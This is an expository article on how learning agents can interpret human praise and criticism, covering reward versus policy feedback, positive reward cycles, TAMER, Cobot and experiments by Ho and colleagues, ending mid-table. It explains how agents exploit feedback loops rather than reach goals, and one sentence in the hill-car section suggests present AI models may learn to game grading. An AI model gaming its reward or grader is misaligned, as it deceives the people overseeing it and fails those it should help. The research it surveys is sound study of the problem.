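# Human input to learning agents as advice, communication or policy feedback instead of reward

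## Reinforcement learning and the ways of reading a human signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In the textbook case, an engineer writes the rule that produces the number, such as a point for a won game or a penalty for a collision. Such a rule is hard to write for many everyday tasks, but a person who could never write one can often still watch the agent and tell it when it is doing well. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces this idea to Alan Turing, who in 1950 described teaching a machine the way one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy, whose "Advice Taker" of 1959 was meant to learn from what people told it.

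When a person supplies the signal, the agent's designer has to decide how the agent should interpret it. The agent could treat the word "good" as a quantity to accumulate or as information about what the person wants. These interpretations often lead to the same behaviour, and their effects differ most when the person makes mistakes, stops giving feedback, changes standards or contradicts someone else.

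### Fido's walk

A dog-training example illustrates the vocabulary. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment about an owner whose puppy, Fido, should walk to the house along a path and keep out of the garden. To keep the sums short, suppose the path has three tiles, one at the start, one in the middle and one at the door, with flowerbeds beside the middle tile.

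The state is the agent's situation, such as Fido standing on the middle tile. An action is something he can do in that state. From the middle tile, he can step forward to the door tile or sideways into the flowers. His policy is his rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance. Currently, he steps forward half the time and into the flowers the other half. The reward is the number he receives after each step. Here it is 10 for entering the house and 0 for anything else, and stepping into the flowers ends the walk.

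The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it is one step further off and 8.1 if it is two steps further off. An agent with γ = 0 would maximize only the next reward.

Three more quantities follow from these, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the key concepts of the field, gives their standard definitions. The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If Fido always goes inside once he reaches the door, stepping forward from the middle tile has a Q of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stepping into the flowers has a Q of 0. The state value V(s) is the average of those action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, so the middle tile has a V of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5. The advantage is the difference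 between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Going forward therefore has an advantage of +4.5 and going into the flowers one of −4.5. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that state under its current policy, so it changes as the policy changes. If Fido improves until he goes forward nine times in ten, the forward step still has a Q of 9, but V has risen to 8.1, so the advantage has shrunk to 0.9. When he always goes forward, the advantage is zero, because the step is as good as it was on the first day but no better than his average.

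Such an agent can learn by Q-learning, a common algorithm in which it keeps an estimate of Q for each state and action. After each step, it adds the reward it received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. If Fido starts with every estimate at 0 and moves halfway each time, his estimate for entering the house from the door tile goes from 0 to 5 the first time he does it. On the next walk, he steps from the middle tile to the door tile and receives no reward, but his estimate for that step still rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The effect of a reward therefore spreads backwards along the route that led to it. An engineer's reward should do this, but it is less clear whether an owner's praise should.

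### What "good" might mean

Fido steps forward from the middle tile and his owner says "Good!" This is what researchers call evaluative feedback, a positive or negative response to something the agent has just done. It can be read in at least five ways.

If the word is read as a reward, Fido should treat it as a number and maximise the total over time. He will then look for whatever routine earns the most praise in the long run, which may not be the walk his owner had in mind.

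Fido could instead treat the word as policy feedback, a label on the action. In Ho and colleagues' formal version, a positive response means the action matches the one the owner wants in that state, and a negative response means it does not. Fido would repeat the forward step on the middle tile without considering how much praise later steps would bring.

A third possibility is to treat the word as a message from a teacher. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms in which the meaning of a response depends on both the behaviour the trainer is trying to teach and the trainer's strategy. Such an agent needs a teacher model, a set of assumptions about how a person's feedback depends on what the person wants. Fido would then learn from the praise of one owner and from the silence of another who only ever scolds.

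Praise can also mean that an action was better than what the learner usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) argues that the advantage, which measures this improvement, is a good model of what people express when they say "good". If Fido read praise this way, he would become more likely to take the praised step without concluding that it was the best one available, and he wouldn't change his behaviour when the praise faded.

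Finally, the word may be evidence about a goal that the owner has and Fido cannot see. She may want him in the house, want her flowers left alone, or like him close by. Each "good" makes some of these goals more likely than others. If a wheelbarrow blocked the path, Fido could find another way round the flowerbeds if he had worked out the goal, but not if he had only collected labels, because he would have none for those tiles. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a household robot in a similar position, which has to learn where its new owners like to keep their things.

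These readings do not always lead to different behaviour. Ho, Cushman and colleagues point out in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that if the lesson is a single choice, such as pressing one lever once, nobody can tell whether the feedback works as an incentive or as a signal. Similarly, when the discount factor γ is 0, the value of a step is the feedback that follows it, so an agent that maximises praise and an agent that reads praise as a label do the same thing. The two agents behave differently when the task has several steps and the learner gives weight to the later ones, as in most tasks worth teaching.

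People also say more than "good" and "bad". Najar and Chetouani separate feedback, which concerns past actions, from guidance, which concerns future ones. "Go left" is guidance. "No, you should have stayed on the path" is corrective feedback, since it rejects the wrong action and names the right one. "Keep off the flowers", said before the agent's first walk, is general advice. A person may also compare two whole walks and say which was better. Designers often use these comparisons to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly a person would rate a behaviour.

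Najar and Chetouani list four places where human input, whatever its form, can enter the learner. The designer can add the owner's number to the existing reward, so that Fido works for R + Rʰ, the 10 for the house plus whatever his owner gives him along the way. The input can instead change the action values, change the probabilities in the policy, or only bias the next decision. Praise added to the reward affects the values of earlier steps, as any other reward does, while the other three methods can limit its effect to the step it was about. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) uses a coarser division, separating signals that supplement the reward, signals that replace it, and guidance used alongside it.

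### Kinds of inconsistency

"Inconsistent" means different things in different papers. In tests of *STAIR* (2025), a method that learns from comparisons between stretches of behaviour, the "inconsistent teacher" is a program that sometimes gives too much weight to the latest moments of what it sees and at other times gives the wrong answer one time in five. In *GAINS* (2026), a method for robots whose human supervisor can take over the controls, the supervisor's interventions are inconsistent because people tire and the robot makes decisions very fast. A method that handles one of these problems may not handle the other. For the readings above, it is useful to distinguish five kinds of trouble.

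The simplest error in human feedback is a mistaken label, as when Fido's owner means to scold him but presses the wrong button. Researchers usually study such errors with a simulated teacher, a program that gives feedback in place of a person, and they set how often it makes a mistake or stays silent. They often measure a teacher's reliability by its consistency C, the probability that a piece of feedback agrees with what the teacher takes to be the right action. At C = 1 the teacher makes no mistakes, and at C = 0.5, if the only choices are "right" and "wrong", the feedback carries no information.

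A single number can leave out which mistakes a teacher makes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) contrasts two simulated teachers that compare pairs of behaviours. The first prefers a walk that scores x to one that scores y with probability exp(x) / (exp(x) + exp(y)), so it errs mainly on close calls. The second favours the higher-scoring walk but flips its answer at random, say one time in ten. If the owner scores the direct walk 9, a long detour round the flowerbeds 7.3 and trampling the flowers 0, the first teacher wrongly prefers the detour to the direct walk about 15 times in 100 and almost never prefers the trampling. The second gets both comparisons wrong 10 times in 100, however large the gap in score, and so produces labels that no reward function can explain.

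Real errors may also cluster. An owner who is fond of roses might misjudge every walk that passes them. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models roughly this kind of teacher and tests a leading error-correction algorithm designed for evenly spread mistakes, leaving corrections tailored to clustered mistakes for later work. Feedback can also arrive late. People respond roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, whose robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. By the time the feedback arrives, the robot has made between 6 and 24 more decisions, so a sound judgement can be applied to the wrong action.

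An owner who praises the detour in the first week and scolds it in the third can have the same goal throughout, even though the change looks like a mistake. The detour reaches the house two steps later than the direct route, so from the middle tile it has a Q of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. If Fido always ploughs into the flowers, V is 0 and the detour has an advantage of +7.29. If he already takes the direct route, V is 9 and the detour has an advantage of −1.71. MacGlashan and colleagues found this pattern in people training a virtual dog. On average, people responded positively to the first step of a mediocre route if the dog had previously behaved badly, and negatively to the same step if it had done as well or better before. Such feedback is called policy-dependent because it changes with how well the agent is currently behaving. This makes it hard to reconcile with a well-known guarantee about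 reward. As Bahrpeyma explains, a designer can add an extra signal of a particular form to the reward without changing which behaviour is best, but the classical version of that result assumes that the rule behind the signal stays fixed.

Silence is also ambiguous, because trainers differ in when they give feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes trainers who reward correct actions and ignore wrong ones, trainers who mostly punish, and trainers who hardly respond at all. If a dog steps forward and hears nothing, the first kind of trainer probably means that it went wrong, the second probably means that it is doing fine, and the third may mean nothing. Some agents record silence as a reward of zero, which is a guess about what the trainer meant. Instructions can also change what silence means.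 In one experiment the paper describes, researchers told trainers that their silence would count as praise, or as criticism, and the agent had to adjust its interpretation to match.

In the fourth kind, every label is correct. Fido's owner gives him a biscuit for every step towards the house and nothing when he turns back. Each biscuit correctly rewards the step it follows, but a dog who wants biscuits does best by pacing up and down the path and never going in. Researchers call this loop a positive reward cycle, and cleaner data would not prevent it.

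People also disagree with one another. When Ho and colleagues in 2015 asked 39 participants to respond to every possible step in Fido's garden, 17 broadly rewarded the correct steps and punished the incorrect ones. Another 17 judged by where the dog was allowed to be, and praised him for staying on the path even as he walked away from the door. If the two groups' feedback is pooled, the step back along the path gets both praise and blame from people most of whom understood the task well. Some systems pool feedback on purpose. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, describe Cobot, an early software agent whose reward function many users built together. Metz and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Where the only standard is subjective taste, a single true reward function might not exist, in which case labels can't be checked against a correct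 answer.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose a program counts how often the owner has called the detour right and how often wrong, and acts on the difference. Occasional mistaken signals then have little effect. But if she praised the detour six times in the first week and criticised it six times in the third, the difference is zero, and the program treats the route as neither good nor bad, even though she was clear both times. A program that adjusts its behaviour after each signal adapts easily when she changes her mind, but each accidental signal pushes it the wrong way until later ones push it back.

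Zhang and colleagues report that MacGlashan and colleagues tested several learning algorithms on synthetic feedback and found that convergence depended critically on whether the feedback was the kind the algorithm assumed. A method that tolerates one flipped label in ten may still fail with a teacher who makes no mistakes but has stopped saying "good".

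## What goes wrong when an agent maximises human feedback

In the 2000s and early 2010s, several research groups built agents that used people's praise and criticism as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The agents learned, and the training logs also recorded how people behave when they control the reward.

### Early systems and their trainers

Cobot was a program in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met in shared rooms and typed what they said and did. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report letting it act unprompted from May to October 2000. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic from the sports pages, introducing two users to each other, starting a word game known as a roll call, or keeping quiet. Anyone in the room could type a command to reward or punish it. A hug also counted as praise and a spank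 as punishment, at a lower value. Cobot credited feedback to its most recent action, and the learning algorithm then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions, as it would with any reward.

In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. Its average reward fell, though researchers normally look for a rise as a sign that reinforcement learning is working. Yet Cobot had learned what its most devoted trainers wanted. One of them, User M, gave 594 of the responses and was fond of roll calls. Cobot's policy for M came to choose a roll call 99% of the time, and its behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls whenever M was in the room.

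Isbell and colleagues give two explanations for the fall. M and another keen trainer gave less feedback as Cobot came to match their tastes, since satisfied users have little reason to keep saying so. Other users probably got bored. LambdaMOO's regulars prized novelty, and a feature that delighted them at first could later annoy them, though the team found this hard to measure. Falling reward can therefore mean that the agent has succeeded or that people are tired of it, and an agent that receives only the reward cannot tell which. If it records silence as zero, it will also unlearn what it got right. For example, suppose Fido moves his estimates halfway towards each new result and no later reward follows. His estimate for a step that used to earn a steady +1 drops to 0.5 after the first silent repetition and 0.25 after the second.

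To handle users who contradicted each other, the team had Cobot keep separate estimates for each user and blend the policies of whoever was in the room, so that one enthusiast could not determine its behaviour for everyone. This left little data for each user. Of the 254 users, 218 gave 20 responses or fewer, and for most people the learned policy stayed close to choosing at random. Some feedback could also be credited to the wrong action. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, note that people had been hugging and spanking Cobot for its older chat functions long before it could learn from them, and that Cobot did not announce which of its actions belonged to the experiment. A spank for a silly answer could therefore count against whatever topic Cobot had last raised.

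Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied the teachers more closely by asking 18 people to train Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. Sophie used Q-learning with a discount of 0.75, and the player could drag the mouse at any moment to send a message with a value between −1 and +1. Seventeen of the 18 succeeded in teaching the task, although it has around 10,000 states.

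About 70% of the messages were positive. Most players gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, so the imbalance was not due to Sophie quickly becoming good at baking. The researchers suggest that people were trying to encourage Sophie, or that they gave up on criticism because Sophie did not visibly react to it. In either case, the total depended on things other than the quality of Sophie's actions.

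Players also used the reward to give advice about future actions. They could attach a message to an object by clicking on it, and 15 of the 18 praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. An empty container on the shelf completes no step of the recipe, so they almost certainly meant "pick this up next". Q-learning cannot represent such a hint and credits the reward to whatever Sophie has just done. If she has just put down the eggs she needs, praise meant for the bowl teaches her to put down eggs. In a second paper, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) changed the robot to accept guidance as well as feedback, and found significant improvements on several measures of learning.

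The researchers had expected players to give less feedback over time, as Cobot's users did. Instead it rose over the first three quarters of training, and many players gave close to one message per action or more. In interviews, players said that they gave more once they realised it was helping. The results may differ because Sophie's players had a cake to finish and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how well she did, while Cobot's users had nothing to finish. Rising feedback suits a reward maximiser no better than falling feedback because, as Thomaz and colleagues point out, standard reinforcement learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

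In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues used rewards from a person to train a third system, a controller for a prosthetic arm. The controller's policy got worse when that person's feedback was inconsistent.

### A loop worth more than the goal

A bias towards praise can make an agent that plans ahead fail at its task, because it can easily create a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that earns net positive reward. Suppose a dog, Fido, gets biscuits for walking to a door. Each step towards the door earns +1, including the step through it, and each step back earns −0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and the walk ends when Fido goes through the door.

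Fido is on the door tile, one step from the house. If he goes in, he gets 1 and nothing more. If he steps back and then forward again, he gets −0.5 now and +1 one step later, which is worth 0.9, so the round trip nets 0.4. He is then on the door tile again, two steps later, where everything counts for 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 as much. Pacing for ever is worth

0.4 + 0.81 × 0.4 + 0.81² × 0.4 + … = 0.4 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.1

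A reward maximiser therefore never goes in. An owner could break the loop by scolding the agent more harshly for stepping back. If each step back earns a reward of −c, pacing is worth (0.9 − c) / 0.19, which falls below 1, the value of going in, only when c exceeds 0.71. Scolding would have to be more than about 70% as strong as praise, but people mostly give praise.

The result depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. For a discount factor γ, the penalty that stops the loop is γ² + γ − 1.

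| Discount γ | Value of pacing for ever (step back −0.5) | Value of going in | Penalty for a step back that stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 | none needed |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 24.6 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | unlimited | 1 | 1.00 |

The owner could also praise the last step more warmly. With a discount factor of 0.9, that praise would have to be worth more than 2.1 ordinary praises. With a factor of 0.99 it would have to be worth about 25, and with a factor of 1 no finite amount would be enough.

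Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the positive circuits problem and were, as far as they knew, the first to connect it with human feedback. They checked records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these, 45 had given more praise than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game had given mostly praise.

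### Reward shaping

Engineers had met such loops in reward shaping, the common practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent find a distant goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state s a fixed score, called its potential and written Φ(s). When the agent moves from s to s′, the extra reward must be

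F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding a reward of this form never changes which policy is best, whatever the original reward is. They also proved that no other form guarantees this in every environment.

To see why this works, let the potentials be −2 on Fido's middle tile, −1 on the door tile and 0 once the walk is over. With a discount of 0.9, stepping from the middle tile to the door now earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1. Stepping back earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8, and going in earns 0 + 1 = 1. A round trip from the door tile earns −0.8 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.19, so pacing for ever is worth 0.19 / (1 − 0.9²) = 1, the same as going in. The two are equal because each step adds the discounted potential of the new state and the next step subtracts it, so everything cancels except the potential of the place where Fido began. The extra rewards therefore favour no route over another, and the engineer's reward of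 10 for entering the house determines the best route.

Human feedback usually breaks the condition. To meet it, the owner would have to penalise every retreat by almost exactly as much as she had rewarded the advance. She would also have to reward some bad behaviour, such as trampling the flowers, which no owner would do. Trampling ends the walk, so from the middle tile it must earn 0 + 2 = 2, the same as the two steps that take Fido inside. Finally, she would have to keep the scores fixed, but people praise a step from a badly behaved dog and scold the same step from a good one.

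Meeting the condition would not help much if the owner's feedback were the only reward, because every route would earn the same total and Fido would have no reason to prefer one over another. The guarantee is useful to an engineer who already has a correct reward and wants to speed up learning, but someone training an agent by praise alone has no such reward.

### TAMER: predicting feedback without adding it up

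Knox and Stone had already proposed another solution in 2009, a method called TAMER. It keeps feedback as a number, but the agent does not try to maximise the total over time. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes the method's three parts.

The first part assigns each signal to the actions it was about. People react late, so TAMER spreads each signal over the recent past according to how long people usually take to respond. In Knox and Stone's main experiments, the signal was spread evenly over the period between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds earlier. If a robot acts every tenth of a second and its trainer presses "good", the action under way gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.2 of the signal, and the two before that get 0.4 each. If the trainer presses twice, the shares add up, so rapid pressing counts as stronger praise.

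Next, TAMER learns to predict the feedback. Each pair of state and action now has a label, the sum of its shares, and a standard supervised learning method fits a function Ĥ(s, a) to those labels. The function generalises to similar states, so praise on one tile slightly raises the prediction for its neighbours. Recent labels count for more than old ones, because Knox and Stone expect a trainer's standards to change during a session. This helps somewhat when a trainer changes her mind, but it also gives too much weight to a recent accidental signal.

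Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in its current state and ignores what comes afterwards. On the door tile, Fido predicts +1 for going in and −0.5 for stepping back, so he goes in. He would still go in if his owner gave +0.5 for stepping back, since only the ranking of the actions on that tile matters. This is the same as reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0.

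TAMER has no fixed rule for interpreting a trainer's silence. In one experiment, every action without a response counted as zero feedback, while in another the model learned only when the trainer had responded. Under the first rule, the predicted feedback for good behaviour can fall if the trainer stops praising it. MacGlashan and colleagues report that a robot using TAMER unlearned a behaviour because praise tapered off.

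### How far ahead an agent should look

Engineers who write their own reward functions rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Knox and Stone collected the values used in earlier work with human reward, partly by writing to the researchers, and found 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for Sophie and 0.9 elsewhere. Pilarski and colleagues used 0.99, but their controller acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its full value. Nobody had remarked on this pattern of heavy discounting before, and Knox and Stone suspected that designers had been avoiding positive circuits without knowing it.

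Knox and Stone first tested the idea on the simulated car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Nineteen people had already trained cars with TAMER. Knox and Stone held the 19 learned predictions of feedback fixed as reward functions and had a reinforcement learning agent maximise each one under discounts from 0 to 1. At a discount of 1, all 19 led to the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. In every case the agent collected more predicted approval at a discount of 1 than at 0, so the poor performance was not a failure to maximise. Many agents drove well early on and then got worse as they learned. The researchers watched five of them, and all five were going round in circles. Training present AI models for high scores may likewise teach them to game the grading instead of helping people.

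In the car experiment, people trained agents that considered only the next signal, and they might have taught differently if the agents had planned ahead. For the second experiment, 42 people therefore trained a simulated robot live, each with a discount of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robot had to cross a grid of 30 squares to find water, which took at least 19 steps. The higher the discount, the less often the robots reached the water. The difference from a discount of 0 was statistically significant at 0.9 but not at 0.7, which roughly matches where the Fido calculation would predict trouble. Thirty-five of the 42 trainers (83%) had created at least one loop with a net gain.

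The trainers tried to adapt. Everyone whose robot had a discount of 0 gave mostly praise, while most of those with a discount of 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishment. One trainer wrote that only the punishment key worked. Constant punishment can teach an agent to reach a goal, since it loses fewer points by finishing sooner. But this fails if a worse ending is quicker to reach. Knox and Stone later put a pit on the grid closer to the start than the water, where an agent minimising its losses would head for the pit.

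A better remedy was to let the agent keep earning reward after it reached the goal. Knox and Stone reran the grid experiment with one change. An agent that reached the water returned to the start and carried on, and later rewards still counted towards earlier actions. In the Fido example, walking the path repeatedly now earns +1 at every step, which is worth 10 at a discount of 0.9, against 2.1 for pacing. On the grid, agents with a discount of 0.99 now did as well as those with lower discounts. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent on live human reward.

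The far-sighted agents also adapted better to change. Knox and Stone took the agents that had mastered the route and blocked it two squares from the water. Of the 19 trained with a discount of 0.99, 9 found another way round, compared with 1 of the 14 trained at 0.9 and none of those trained with lower discounts. An agent that considers only the next signal learns a list of moves, and its trainer has to supply a new one whenever the surroundings change. TAMER is immune to loops but has this limitation. But 10 of the 19 far-sighted agents failed too, so they had learned the goal only in part.

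This success depended on the environment being very small. The agent recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large environment, where algorithms mostly update the states near the agent. When Knox and Stone switched to an algorithm that works this way, agents took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, up from 93. They again suspect that praise is the cause. Every estimate starts at zero and praise raises the estimates of places the agent has visited, so the agent prefers to stay near them.

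In the version with the pit, where reaching either the pit or the water ended the walk, the weaker algorithm reached the water significantly more often than the thorough one. Knox and Stone think this was because it was less likely to find the loops. A better optimiser is usually a better learner, but when total feedback is the wrong objective, optimising it less well can help. For practical use they recommend agents that consider only immediate feedback, and they leave far-sighted learning from human reward as a research problem.

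### Where treating feedback as reward works

Treating feedback as reward still has advantages. It is simple, because the designer needs no theory of how people teach and can use any standard algorithm. With this approach, Cobot learned what User M liked, and 17 of 18 people taught a robot to bake. MacGlashan and colleagues, who prefer another interpretation, accept that standard algorithms are appropriate if the feedback follows a fixed rule and the trainer intends the agent to maximise that feedback. The trainer must then make sure that the rule has no loopholes.

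An owner who understood this could say "good" only when Fido goes into the house and otherwise stay silent. Pacing would earn nothing, going in would earn 1, and Fido would be free to discover a shorter path than the one she had in mind. Few people teach this way unprompted. Knox and Stone let their trainers choose their own strategy, and several described something closer to praising each move they would have made themselves. Praising only the goal is also slow, since Fido would hear nothing until he happened to walk through the door.

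## How people use praise and punishment when they teach

When a trainer's praise leads an agent to go round in circles, the trainer may have designed a poor incentive, or may have meant the praise as a message instead. Better instructions might help people who are designing incentives badly, but if they are sending messages, the agent has to change. Over several years, Ho and colleagues, who are psychologists and computer scientists, tried to find out which explanation is closer to the truth by asking what kind of learner people's feedback would teach.

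The incentive view has the longer history. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) recounts how psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s tried to explain children's upbringing with principles from experiments on laboratory animals. On this view, a scolding teaches in the same way as a bee sting. The approach had some successes, but the field moved on to learning by observation and instruction without a good account of what praise and scolding do.

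### Two learners

The first of the group's two learners is the familiar reward maximiser, with the teacher's feedback as its only reward.

The second is the action-signalling learner. It assumes that the teacher has a target policy in mind, a right action for every state, and it treats each response as evidence about what that policy is. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence comes in:

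P(target | history) ∝ P(target) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, target) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, target) × …

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(target) is the prior, the probability the learner gave that policy before any feedback. Each later term is the probability that the teacher would give response f to action a in state s if that policy were the target. In every state, the learner then takes the action with the highest total probability across the policies that choose it.

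The learner also needs a rule for how likely each response is. In the 2019 version, f runs from −1 for an electric shock to +1 for a biscuit, and

P(f | action is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βf))

P(f | action is wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(βf))

where β, set to 2 in the experiments, controls how sharply the learner expects the teacher to separate right from wrong. Suppose Fido is on the door tile, can go in or step back, and thinks either equally likely to be right. He goes in and his owner praises him, which counts as +0.5. The two formulas give 0.73 and 0.27, so he is now 73% sure that going in is right. Later he steps back and she scolds him, at −0.5. The evidence multiplies, and he is 88% sure. If she says nothing, f is 0, both formulas give 0.5, and his belief stays where it was.

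If the learner starts with every policy equally likely, the probability that an action is right in a state is proportional to e raised to β times the sum of all feedback the action has received there. The learner therefore needs to store only one running total for each action in each state. Occasional accidental feedback has little effect, but the learner adapts slowly when the teacher changes her mind.

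The running-total learner keeps what it has learned when feedback stops, which matters because teachers eventually leave. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues imagine a student, Allen, whose mentor praises short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates and the mentor stops reading his work, he goes on writing clearly, whereas a reward maximiser would unlearn the habit once the praise stopped. The researchers also want learners to draw conclusions about actions nobody has commented on. A toddler scolded for climbing on a chair might work out that climbing from the chair to the counter and playing with the knife there are also bad ideas. The running-total learner cannot do this if it starts with all policies equally likely, because feedback on one tile then gives it no information about the next. To generalise, it needs a prior that links the tiles.

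### Why the loop is a test

The two learners behave alike on a single choice, so the researchers needed a task on which the same feedback would teach one and mislead the other. They could use a task with a positive reward cycle, which is a loop of actions whose feedback adds up to a net gain. The signalling learner never adds up feedback along a route, so the net gain does not affect its behaviour. The maximiser does add it up, and can get more reward by repeating the loop than by reaching the goal.

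Ho and colleagues define a positive reward cycle strictly, as a loop that departs from the target policy and gives a maximiser more discounted feedback than following the target would. They prove that if a teacher's feedback follows a fixed rule and contains such a loop, the target is not the best policy for the maximiser, so a maximiser that learns properly ends up with a different one. Teachers therefore have a reason to remove these loops if they are offering incentives, but not if they are marking actions right or wrong.

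The strict definition matters when interpreting the evidence because a learner that discounts heavily will not pursue a loop with a small net gain. Counting every net-positive loop therefore somewhat overstates the problem.

### Thirty-nine people and 24 dogs

The experiments use a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, so the correct route is up, up, right, right. The other four tiles are garden.

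In the first experiment, which Ho and colleagues published in 2015, 39 people recruited online watched 24 differently coloured dogs each take one step, covering every possible step on the grid. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ranged from a shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to "a few delicious treats". Each dog appeared only once, so participants could not respond to its past behaviour.

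The researchers then added up each person's feedback along a loop that goes up, up, right, then down through the garden and back to the start. Somebody who only marks steps as right or wrong will praise four of the loop's six steps and punish two. Of the 39 people, 36 gave a positive total, and the average was +1.20.

The participants might have thought that a scolding hurts a dog far more than praise pleases it, in which case the loop would not tempt the dog. When the researchers asked, 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. In the 2019 paper, Ho and colleagues reanalysed the same data, counting only the loops that a person's own answers implied a dog would like, and found that 36 people had still made at least one. They also computed what an agent that perfectly maximised each person's feedback would do. At a discount of 0.99, the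 agent returned to a tile it had already visited in 38 of 39 cases, and the result held across other discounts, which answers most of the worry about weak loops.

A clustering analysis of how people taught produced the two groups of 17 mentioned earlier and left five people in neither. The group that marked steps right or wrong fits the signalling model. The other group praised any step along the path. The researchers call this state training, and neither of their models predicted it. Confusion about the task explains little of it, since 12 of the 17 had mentioned the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn. The group sizes are uncertain, because the 2019 analysis of the same responses used a different measure of distance and found groups of 15 and 16, with eight people in neither. The researchers judged that only one person in the whole sample taught in a way that would suit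 a maximiser.

The slider arguably mixed incentives, such as a shock, with comments, such as "Bad dog." In a follow-up, 40 people used a scale of purely physical responses (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and 40 used a purely verbal one. Most people in both groups made loops (36 and 35, respectively).

### A dog that improves

People might train their own dogs differently from how they give feedback on strangers' dogs, so in the second 2015 experiment 37 people each trained a single dog over eight game days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever the person did, though nobody rated it as wholly unresponsive. It behaved perfectly on days six and seven, then walked the loop on day eight. Of the 37 people, 24 gave the loop a net positive total, down from 36 of 39 when people judged isolated steps, and the average total fell to +0.67.

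People praised correct steps less as the dog got better, as someone would when weaning a dog off treats. If this decline had continued, the loops might have disappeared, which would have weakened the case against the incentive view.

The 2019 paper reports a longer version in which 41 people trained a dog that did everything right for seven days in a row before walking the loop on day 12. The average total for the loop was now +0.19, which is not distinguishable from zero (95% interval −0.17 to +0.55). Correct steps still earned about 0.43 that day, close to ordinary praise. Ho and colleagues point out that other loops may have survived, and that anyone trying to remove loops could have done so in a day by cutting praise sharply. Both points are fair, but this experiment is still the weakest part of their case. Praise had been dropping by about 0.05 a day, and would have reached zero about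 nine days later if the decline had continued in a straight line.

The signalling model does not explain the decline either, because it ties feedback only to whether the action is right, and a step that was correct on day three is still correct on day 12. People evidently take account of what the dog already knows. A later interpretation includes this by defining feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour.

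### Teaching learners that answer back

The third set of experiments provides the strongest evidence because its learners responded to what people did. Each of three studies had 180 participants, 30 for each of six learning algorithms.

| Learner | What it does with feedback | Its two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free maximiser | Uses Q-learning to find, by trial and error, which moves lead to more feedback | Estimates start at 0, or optimistically at +3.5 |
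| Model-based maximiser | Knows the map, records the feedback for each move and plans the route that earns most | Expected feedback starts at 0, or optimistically at +1 |
| Action-signalling learner | Infers the target policy by Bayes' rule | Gives equal weight to all 2,592 possible policies, or considers only the 398 that would be best if each tile were worth −1, 0 or +1 |

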